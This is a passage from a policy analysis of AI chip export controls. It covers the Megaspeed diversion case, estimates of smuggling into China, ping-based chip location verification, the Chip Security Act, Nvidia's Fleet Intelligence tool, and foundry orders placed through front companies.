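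The visit was unlikely to account for the chips, because the figure of 136,000 imported chips comes from customs records in Malaysia and Indonesia, where Singaporean officers have no authority. Nvidia's staff also visited the company's data centres. According to an account carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, more than half of the imported hardware was from Nvidia's newer Blackwell line, which includes the B200, but the visitors saw only a few thousand Blackwell chips. An Nvidia official said that Nvidia had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China. The official declined to say whether the chips in storage explained the difference.

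Nvidia has also said that all the chips were accounted for on site and that it found no evidence of diversion, according to Thairath Online. This may be true, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding no diversion. A stronger test would compare the serial numbers in the suppliers' records with those that inspectors read from the chips. Megaspeed would then have to produce or explain each recorded chip that inspectors did not find.

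Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026, at the FBI's request. In The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026), an unnamed Indonesian official says police found server racks, apparently never unpacked, but no AI chips. He also alleges that most of Megaspeed's hardware probably passed through Indonesia and that investigators believe much of it went on to China, a claim for which he is the only source. The empty racks are consistent with diversion to China, but also with the chips being in the other space the company rents in West Java.

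Inspectors who visit a site can confirm that particular servers were there that day and, if they switch the servers on and read their identities, that the servers are genuine. They cannot tell from the visit where missing chips went, whether the chips present will still be there next month, or who is using them. Megaspeed rents out computing power, so even a perfect count would not have shown whether its customers were in China. Renting to customers there could have been lawful in 2025.

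Nvidia's refusal to sell may not have cut off supplies either. *Months Before Nvidia Row, US Urged Indonesia To Raid Megaspeed Unit* (2026), a Reuters report carried by NDTV, describes shipping records that list imports of Nvidia hardware by the Indonesian subsidiary between 2024 and 2026. Its suppliers included a subsidiary of the server maker Gigabyte. To cut off a buyer, a chip designer that sells through server makers has to make sure they stop selling to that buyer too.

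Resolving the case will require records from several countries, but Wong said that when Singapore asked the United States for information, "not all of it was forthcoming". Megaspeed has hired a US law firm to take a full inventory of its chips, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. The inventory will be informative only if the firm checks it against the suppliers' records as well as Megaspeed's own.

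### The licence for five countries

The Remote Access Rule's licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian company can't lawfully resell its chips to another company in Malaysia without a licence. BIS decides applications case by case, and considers how well the country's own export controls work and how closely it cooperates with US enforcement.

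The exemption for US-headquartered buyers also covers their foreign subsidiaries, but it applies only if someone reports the transaction to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The National Law Review says these reports include the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. An enforcer could use them to work out how many chips of each type should be at a site. The list does not include serial numbers, so an inspector could not use the reports alone to tell the original chips from borrowed ones, or to trace a chip found in Shenzhen to its first buyer. The reports also do not cover what happens to the chips after the transaction.

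The licence would have covered some of the alleged schemes but not others. Lui's shipments to Malaysia and Singapore would have needed one. So would those in the Super Micro case, if Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) is right that the unnamed buyer was in Bangkok. A false application might still have succeeded, but officials would have had a reason to investigate the buyer before $2.5 billion of servers left the manufacturer. Straw purchasers inside the United States, like those alleged in Gatekeeper, would not have needed a licence. Smugglers can also change countries. The research group C4ADS (2026) found shipments that had reached China or Hong Kong through India, which is not one of the five.

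Megaspeed is now subject to this requirement and is also on the Entity List. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues that the listing will have little effect because BIS left out a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods, and TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* reports, however, that advanced chips already fall under the foreign direct product rule. For those chips, the listing replaces case-by-case review with a presumption of denial.

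### How many chips reach China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers work from different kinds of evidence. C4ADS searched trade data and Chinese procurement records for explicit mentions of restricted chips. This method finds well-documented cases but misses any shipment that smugglers described as something else. CNAS says *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, combines open-source evidence with a probabilistic model. Epoch AI adds up published allegations of diverted or missing chips, and separately estimates the resale market from the number of vendors and the size of their deals.

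| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2023 paper | 2023 | Probably hundreds of chips, possibly low thousands |
| CNAS, 2025 paper | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips; median about 140,000 |
| Epoch AI, allegations only | To the end of 2025 | Almost 300,000 H100-equivalents |
| C4ADS, trade data | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million |
| C4ADS, procurement records | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million |

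These figures do not all measure the same thing. Epoch AI says its total is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because few of the allegations have been proved in court and the total leaves out undiscovered smuggling. Its resale estimate draws on the CNAS work, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates.

The prosecutions allow a rough comparison with CNAS's estimates. If each of the 27 servers in Lui's alleged order held eight H100s, each chip cost about $35,000. At that price, the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro indictment would buy about 71,000 chips, or half of CNAS's median for 2024. The purchases ran over two years, and prosecutors do not say that every server went to China. Even so, a few schemes of this size would reach the middle of CNAS's range. According to Business Today, the US government says it has charged 17 people in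 six investigations into alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars.

Nvidia considers diversion insignificant. After Lui's arrest it called smuggling "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically". That may be true for smugglers who are caught, but the others can resell chips for up to twice the manufacturer's price. Whether the volume is significant depends on the comparison. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power is about 3 per cent of the world's total, which is small beside Nvidia's legitimate sales. But the alleged total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents is about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself.

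## Verifying a chip's location from its replies

Megaspeed's chips were hard to count partly because someone had to travel to each site and look. Ping-based location verification lets an enforcer check a working chip remotely. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark.

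GPS would be more precise than timed replies, but its signals seldom get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who built a GPS spoofer for about $200. Timed replies may only place a chip to within several hundred kilometres, but that is enough to tell whether it is in Malaysia or China.

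### From a challenge to a circle on the map

A check has four steps:

1. The landmark generates a random number, the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with its own secret key, which the manufacturer stored inside it, and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock and confirms that the signature came from that chip's key.
4. The landmark halves the round-trip time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest possible distance to the chip.

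Because the challenge is new each time, the chip's owner can't record a reply in advance. The signature stops the owner from having another computer near the landmark answer for the chip. Only the landmark needs a reliable clock.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The signal had to go out and back, so it spent at most 2 milliseconds on each leg:

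2 × 200 = 400 km

If the chip's reply arrives 4 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request, the chip is within about 400 km of the landmark, assuming the signal went by fibre. A radio or laser link could carry the signal at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which raises the limit to 600 km. The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables bend, routers delay data and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Each millisecond these add to the round trip raises the fibre limit by 100 km.

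IAPS worked through an example with real network timings and a landmark in Osaka. A signal from a data centre in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds one way, so a chip that replied this fast would be at most 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. The circle includes part of North Korea, but IAPS thought that country's internet links were too poor for such a fast reply. A signal from Shanghai took 24.24 milliseconds, which gives a circle with a radius of 4,848 km. A chip that replied this slowly could be in either Shanghai or Tokyo, so its owner would have failed to show that it is outside China, and the regulator would have a reason to investigate.

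If the test assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip's circle grows to about 1,400 km and just reaches Shanghai, so an honest owner in Tokyo would fail. In IAPS's trials with real timings, this stricter limit seemed likely to fail honest chips often, perhaps more than half the time.

A nearer landmark usually solves this. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a reply that reaches a landmark there within 12 milliseconds can't have come from China, even if the signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Locations close to a border are harder to verify. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a reply would have to reach a landmark in Gdansk in under a millisecond to rule Kaliningrad out.

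### Why delay can't bring a chip closer

An owner can delay a reply, which widens the circle of possible locations, but can't make it arrive sooner than a signal could cover the distance. A relay near the landmark doesn't help, because it lacks the key and has to pass the challenge on to the real chip. The owner of a chip in Shanghai could therefore make Brazil a possible location, but no fibre link would bring the chip inside the 933 km circle around Osaka.

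This protection works only if the test is whether the chip is inside a circle. Some methods instead estimate the chip's position from several landmarks, using typical internet speeds. IAPS cites an experiment in which added delays moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping notice. Private fibre can also make a distant chip seem nearer than its ordinary internet traffic would suggest, but light travels no faster in private fibre, so the limit of 200 km per millisecond still holds. A laser or radio link could exceed that limit, though IAPS doubts it would be practical, because converting the signal from fibre and back also takes time.

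The landmarks must be trustworthy. In another study that IAPS cites, an attacker who manipulated a third of the landmarks shifted the estimated position by about 700 km. This is a reason to keep landmarks out of countries whose governments might seize them.

If the chip measures the delay to landmark servers itself, its owner can impersonate those servers. Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus gives an example in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. A chip inside a private data centre could register a Google server as 5 milliseconds away when the server is a fake. He proposes making the landmarks prove their identity too.

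### What a reply proves

A fast, correctly signed reply shows that a device holding a particular key was within a certain distance of the server that challenged it when it replied. The non-working replicas described in the Super Micro indictment would have failed this test immediately.

Timed replies are a check on smuggling and diversion across borders, but they don't show who owns a chip, who is using it or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the location check in either case, as would one sold without a licence to a Chinese company's local subsidiary. Other mechanisms have to cover ownership and remote access.

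The replies also show only that the responder holds the chip's key, so a device in Malaysia with a copied key could answer for a chip in China. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), points out that Nvidia stores the key on the chip itself, where extracting it would take highly specialised tools. That would deter most brokers but perhaps not a state. Keys could also be taken from discarded chips, so operators need to report and destroy those chips properly.

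In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### What silence should count as

Chips can't reply while they are in transit or storage, or at a site kept off the internet for security. Hidden trackers can follow chips in transit. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites a Reuters report that US authorities have put such trackers in shipments they considered high-risk.

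Most silent chips will have an innocent explanation. At the fault rate of the US supercomputing centre mentioned earlier, about 4,500 chips in every million would fail each year. Treating silence as a breach would therefore lead to thousands of false accusations against honest owners, but ignoring it would let a smuggler defeat the system by unplugging the network cable. An enforcer can avoid both problems by treating silence like a slow reply, which means only that the owner has not yet shown where the chip is. The owner would then have a fixed time to reconnect the chip, produce it or document its failure, and an inspector would visit if the owner did none of these. New chips would need a deadline for their first reply, because a smuggled chip may never go online.

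Timed replies used this way make inspections far more efficient. Suppose a register lists a million chips, of which 10,000 have been smuggled and kept offline and another 20,000 are silent for legitimate reasons. An inspector choosing at random from the whole register would need 299 checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding a smuggled chip. If the inspector first excluded every chip that had replied, a third of the remainder would be smuggled, so eight checks would be enough. The advantage shrinks as more lawful chips stay offline. If half a million were silent, the inspector would need about 150 checks.

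### Landmarks, costs and the comparison with inspections

Much of the necessary hardware is already in place. Petrie, a former firmware engineer at Intel, thinks Nvidia would need only a firmware update to let its chips answer landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the method worked in a demonstration on H100 chips, with servers from Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, as landmarks. So an enforcer might be able to rent landmarks instead of building them. But a demonstration can't show how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips, some with owners trying to defeat it.

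Cost estimates vary with the number of landmarks. In 2024, IAPS estimated that several dozen at most would be enough to show that chips were outside restricted countries. It estimated that each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. At those prices, 40 landmarks would cost between $300,000 and $900,000 over three years, which fits IAPS's overall figure of less than $1 million. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, is 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total.

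Even the higher figure is small compared with the value of the chips, and it would grow little as more chips were sold. Inspection costs, however, rise with the number of chips. Aarne and Grunewald's plan for private inspectors would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, so at five million chips it would cost as much as the most expensive landmark network.

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared methods more fully in *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. *Tracking AI Chips* assessed five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. To qualify, a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure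 and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria, and the others all fell short on security.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification. This is stronger evidence than a single cost estimate because the result did not depend on one set of assumptions, but no large programme of either kind exists to check the model against. Feldgoise also says that ping-based verification has serious limitations, and he would keep inspections for following up suspicious results.

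A company's sworn statement, which was not one of the five methods, would probably not meet the first test because someone would have to verify it by other means.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exporters to have a way to verify where their advanced chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a companion bill in the House days later. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version on 26 March 2026.

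The committee's text of the bill allows much more than on-chip trackers, which BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* says the bill relies on. Its definition of a "chip security mechanism", quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic on-site audits or inventories qualify. Company statements and ping-based signals also qualify, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which methods to accept.

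That choice largely determines what the law could detect. An importer would find it hard to hide the loss of thousands of chips if Commerce insisted on timed replies backed by surprise inspections, but if it accepted statements alone, a front company could comply by signing another form. Rehman also objects that the word "periodic" does not require surprise visits. But the flexibility has a purpose. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, presents on-site audits as the option for data centres that stay off the internet.

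Commerce would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, compared with 180 days in the original bill. The requirement would apply to covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are already feasible when the bill becomes law.

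Under another clause, the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch, which lets someone disable a chip remotely, or geofencing, which restricts a chip outside an approved area. That clause alone would not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it and claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" such functions.

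As of early December 2026, the bill is not law. Its best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that an amendment had added companion versions of the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the Senate's text. Congress still has to settle the final wording.

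Support grew in November after reports about Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called new limits highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI puts the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 per cent, though that is not a forecast for the Chip Security Act in particular.

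### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool of this kind. In December 2025 it confirmed that it was building software for data centre operators to monitor their chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes the location feature as an optional update that estimates a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The feature uses the chips' confidential-computing functions, which protect data during processing and let a chip prove what software it is running. Nvidia planned to start with its Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older models.

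Besides reply times, the tool, Fleet Intelligence, collects data on power use, temperature, hardware status and system settings, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026). The chip's factory-installed certificate signs these readings before the software sends them to Nvidia.

Smugglers had no reason to install the tool while it was optional, though it could help honest operators track their chips. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to use it. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of chips for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check sites after delivery. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips.

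That is fewer than the 136,000 or more chips that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. The requirement also leaves out buyers that are not neoclouds, so a front company could still order servers for another stated purpose. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers that don't comply. Nvidia could refuse further sales, but it would lose revenue. It also runs the servers that produce the evidence and has a commercial interest in the result. BIS would have a more independent check if it ran some landmarks itself and compared the replies with export records.

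### Objections to location checks

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster says they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account when MIT Technology Review asked. Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence that the basic function is feasible, because the company requires customers to verify chip locations with its software. "Untested" is a fairer criticism, because nobody has published results from a large deployment in which determined owners tried to cheat.

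*The Chip Security Act*, a Foundation for American Innovation paper supporting the bill, concedes that software-based checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be. But it argues that such hardware needs much more research, while software is a cheap deterrent now. This argument is strongest for large data centres, where a smuggler would have to keep thousands of false replies consistent for years.

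Security specialists also worry that attackers could exploit any access that the Chip Security Act would add to a chip. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design that gave officials a built-in way to decrypt private communications. Only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper chip.

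Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, replies that location verification adds no real new point of attack, whereas a remote shutdown function might. A timed reply contains a signature and reveals neither the data on the chip nor its exact address. This answers the Clipper comparison well, because the landmark gains no access to anything the owner has encrypted. It is less convincing for a tool like Fleet Intelligence, which also sends out readings of power use and system settings. Those readings give an intruder more to steal, and a flaw in the software could affect every site that has to install it. A regulator could limit the risk by asking only for the signed reply.

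China's government suspects that location checks are a cover for remote control. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to a report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips contain kill switches or backdoors. Transformer points out that checking a chip's location by timing its replies requires neither.

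The denial may not reassure a foreign buyer, who can't easily inspect the firmware and has to trust each later update. The bill's opponents argue that these buyers will turn to Chinese suppliers like Huawei. Burga expects the opposite in countries that the US government only partly trusts, because officials could approve more sales there if they could check where the chips were. Both effects are plausible, and neither side has measured them.

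The Chinese government also has reason to doubt that the checks will be limited to location. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting.

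## Ordering chips from foundries through front companies

A company under US export restrictions that designs its own AI chips needs a foundry to make them, but the foundries that make the most advanced chips can't lawfully make them for it without a licence. The company can try to get round this by having a front company place the order. Location checks on the chips would need the designer's help, which the company has no reason to give.

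Ordering chips through a front company differs from smuggling because nobody diverts a finished chip meant for someone else. The front company gives the foundry a design, pays for the wafers and receives the dies, so no distributor is missing a server and Nvidia's sales records have no gap. The front company lies about whose design it is, who will use the chips and often how powerful they are. The customs papers may be accurate, since the front company can be the real recipient. The National Law Review lists the manufacture of Chinese designs at foreign foundries as a separate route to computing power, alongside renting and diversion.

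### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

The best-known case concerns Huawei, the Chinese company that designs Ascend AI processors. The United States has restricted Huawei's chip supply since 2020, but Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer, was still able to order advanced dies from TSMC.

In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study how they were made, found a TSMC die inside a Huawei Ascend 910B. The die reportedly matched one that Sophgo had ordered. According to Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete*, a Dutch summary of Reuters reporting, TSMC stopped deliveries to Sophgo as soon as this was discovered, and the US government later blacklisted Sophgo. Sophgo has denied doing business with Huawei.

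The discovery of the die, the halt in deliveries and the blacklisting are well documented, but no court has tested the allegation that Sophgo acted for Huawei. The published case against TSMC is about carelessness rather than intent. An analyst told Reuters that TSMC could be liable because the risk of its technology reaching a company like Huawei was too high.

The number of dies is much less certain. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that more than 2 million were obtained through front companies, but doesn't explain how the figure was reached. An Ascend 910B uses one such die and the later 910C uses two, so 2 million dies would be enough for 2 million 910Bs or 1 million 910Cs. The real output would be lower because some dies fail during packaging.

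On the cautious assumption that each die scored only 4,800 TPP, the minimum for the most tightly controlled class of chip, two million of them would have the computing power of about 600,000 H100s. That is twice the total that Epoch AI reached by adding up published smuggling allegations. The comparison is rough, but a single customer account at a foundry may have supplied more computing power than all of those alleged smuggling schemes together.

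Reuters also reported that the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC and that a fine could reach $1 billion or more. As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the investigation has led to a penalty. Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) lists the most notable BIS settlements from early in the year, which involved Exyte, Applied Materials and Teledyne FLIR but not TSMC.

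### The presumption in the January 2025 rule

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to treat an order as suspicious if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside the die in most AI chips. BIS (2025) later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have an outside packager build it into a more powerful product.

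The rule BIS issued in January 2025 reversed the starting point. The foundry now has to assume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless it has a specified reason to think otherwise. It works through these steps:

1. The foundry checks its own manufacturing process. The presumption applies to logic chips made with the "16/14 nanometer" process or a finer one, or with transistors that are not flat.
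2. It checks the designer. The presumption falls away if BIS has approved the designer or if the designer counts as "authorized".
3. If neither applies, it looks at the packaging. The presumption also falls away if the foundry, or a packager on a BIS list, packages the chip and attests that the finished product is below a transistor limit. A foundry that does its own packaging must do it outside China, Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo.
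4. If no exception applies, the foundry must follow all the rules for a controlled data-centre chip, including any licence requirement.

BIS began with 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Infineon, and about two dozen approved packagers. Before adding a company, a committee of several US agencies examines the company's ownership, export-control record and ability to prevent diversion, and may ask for a site visit. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot qualify.

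Authorised status requires much less vetting. The designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country in group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The designer must also give the foundry information, including the products and quantities sold, which the foundry passes to BIS every quarter. The foundry fills in a customer-check form with questions such as whether the final destination is a freight company or whether anyone seems to be overpaying. It must investigate any unexplained "yes" before it goes ahead.

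The transistor limit is 30 billion for the whole package. For products without HBM it rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, presumably to leave room for ordinary processors to grow. The foundry calculates the count by multiplying the area of each die by the number of transistors its process can fit on a square millimetre, then adding up the dies in the package. If a process fits 90 million per square millimetre, a 200-square-millimetre die counts as 18 billion, so two of them in one package count as 36 billion and exceed the 30 billion limit. The limit applies to the finished product because a per-die limit would allow such a package.

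BIS chose manufacturing process and transistor count as measures because they are easier to verify than performance. A foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packager.

### What changed in April and November 2026

Authorised status was meant to be temporary. From 13 April 2026, a designer would have kept the status only if it had applied for full approval, and then for no more than 180 days. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026 and changed nothing else. The bureau said that designers needed more time to apply and that it needed more time to process applications. A designer that applies on the last day will lose its authorised status at the end of June 2027 if the bureau has not approved it by then.

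The Remote Access Rule of November 2026 tightened the exceptions. According to the National Law Review, foundries and packagers can generally no longer rely on an attestation about the finished chip if the designer is in a country of concern or has its ultimate parent there. The countries of concern are those to which AI chips already needed a licence, plus Malaysia and the four others that the rule added. Foundries have to check the designer's location and its parent's separately, so moving a Chinese-owned design office to Tokyo doesn't restore the exception.

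The Remote Access Rule also requires a licence to send a controlled data-centre chip to any country if the chip's designer is neither approved nor authorised. Previously, a foundry could often ship such chips to a packager in a friendly country without a licence, and a front company could arrange the next step. BIS also said that its existing controls on chips "for an entity" headquartered in China apply when that entity buys them indirectly. Holland & Knight report that BIS believes this was always the law and advises companies that broke it to come forward.

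The table applies the rules to some hypothetical orders for an advanced chip.

| Designer and order | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned designer; 20 billion transistors; approved packager | The packager's attestation exempts the chip | Generally treated as a controlled chip |
| Malaysian designer; 20 billion transistors; approved packager | The packager's attestation exempts the chip | Generally treated as a controlled chip |
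| Chinese-owned designer; 45 billion transistors | Controlled chip; needs a licence | Controlled chip; needs a licence |
| Israeli designer without approval; 45 billion transistors | Controlled chip; licence depends on destination and buyer | Needs a licence for every destination |
| Japanese designer with a hidden Chinese parent; 45 billion transistors | Passes as authorised if the parent stays hidden | The same until 31 December 2026; then it must apply for approval |

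Sophgo is a Chinese company, so even an order it placed openly for a large AI die would have needed a licence under the January 2025 rule. The weak point is now the Japanese company in the last row. Its order breaks the rule, but the foundry will notice only if it discovers the company's hidden parent.

### What each check could notice

Ownership checks are the only checks that can stop an order before the foundry makes anything. They work best when a barred company owns the front company, because share registers and annual accounts may reveal the connection. They are much weaker when only a private contract links the two. A perfect search of Sophgo's ownership would have shown that it was Chinese, which was already known, but might not have shown that its dies were meant for Huawei. BIS says it has seen persistent efforts to use intermediaries and shell companies, so a clean ownership record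 should not be enough for a foundry to accept an order.

The size of an order can also help identify a front company. If a wafer yields 60 working dies, 2 million dies require about 33,000 wafers. A foundry can ask a little-known designer what products will use so many chips and who has agreed to buy them. BIS could compare the answers with the quarterly reports. This check doesn't require the chip design or a full ownership history, but it would miss a barred company that split its orders among several fronts.

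A foundry needs a chip's layout to make it, and large blocks of repeated arithmetic circuits and connections for HBM in that layout would suggest an AI chip. But the Bureau of Industry and Security found that contracts may prohibit foundries from analysing confidential design files, and that performance is hard to judge from a file. It would be more practical to compare the layout with images of a barred company's earlier chips, if a foundry or teardown firm already had them, because reused blocks could reveal who designed the new chip.

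Such checks are still needed when the designer is approved. Some approved companies, including Broadcom and Marvell, design custom chips for other firms. If one of them took on a front company as a client, the foundry would see a trusted name on the order, and detection would depend on the designer's own customer checks.

Packaging records can also help investigators notice a false description. A packager can see how many dies and memory stacks go into each product, so if a customer says it is making a network chip but asks for six stacks of HBM, the packager has good reason to question the order. Since December 2024, US rules have also controlled some HBM directly, so a barred company with a supply of dies still has to obtain the memory. These checks fail if the foundry hands over bare dies and the customer packages them in China, where no approved packager will report on them. The presumption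 is meant to prevent this by keeping such dies subject to export controls.

In a teardown, an analyst buys the finished processor, removes the packaging and examines the die under a microscope for features typical of a particular foundry and process. This requires no cooperation from the foundry, the front company or the barred designer. The result is hard to dispute, and analysts need few samples. If a fifth of the processors on sale contained a foreign die, 14 random teardowns would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. But a teardown doesn't show who ordered the die, so investigators still need the foundry's records. Teardowns also can't work if the barred company keeps every processor in its own data centres.

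On-chip mechanisms are almost useless against this method because the barred company designs the circuits and writes the firmware. It can leave out location verification or install keys that only it controls. The foundry manufactures chips from the layout it receives, and to add a hidden reporting circuit it would have to redesign a customer's chip without permission. A register of exported Nvidia chips would not help either, because it would not include these chips.

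### Why a late discovery costs so much

TSMC could stop further deliveries to Sophgo but had no way to recover the dies it had already shipped. Dies are small and keep well, so a barred company can store them and package them over several years. A late discovery still makes it possible to cut off the front company and warn other foundries, and officials can look for purchases of the HBM that the dies need.

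Even with the new reporting, BIS might not learn about a shipment for four months. Dies that a foundry ships on 1 May fall in the quarter that ends on 31 July, and the report for that quarter is due on 31 August. At 80,000 dies a month, which would total 2 million in about two years, the foundry could ship 320,000 before BIS read the first report. BIS would find out much sooner if foundries had to report new customers before starting production, but the rule doesn't require this.

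### How much a foundry can be expected to know

Foundries can fairly argue that they can't verify everything. Their customers guard their designs, outside packagers may finish the chips, and a competent front company will have answers ready for a customer-check form. Stricter rules also burden honest designers. Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for Israeli companies, which can't become authorised because Israel is outside the eligible groups, and so must already have approval or apply for a licence. Morrison Foerster say some of the November revisions were unexpected and will have major implications for a wide range of industries.

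BIS expected the January 2025 rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year at 29.4 minutes each, or about 184 hours of paperwork. This estimate excludes the wait for a decision, which could be a far greater burden than the paperwork for a start-up that has booked factory time. The eight-month extension in April suggests that BIS was also struggling with the pace of approvals.

The argument for stricter duties is that few foundries can make advanced chips, so checking their orders is far easier than tracking finished chips through thousands of resellers. One missed customer can also do more damage than many smugglers. BIS found that designers in the eligible countries account for the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so most business can continue without licences while officials concentrate on the rest.

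Fines give foundries some reason to check their customers more carefully. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* reports that Applied Materials, a maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, paid about $252 million in February 2026, the legal maximum of twice the value of the sales. Under the same limit, a $1 billion fine for TSMC would require at least $500 million in unlawful sales. If half of that were profit, the expected fine would exceed the profit once the chance of paying it rose above 25 per cent. This calculation doesn't apply to the barred designer, which has its dies whether or not the foundry pays.

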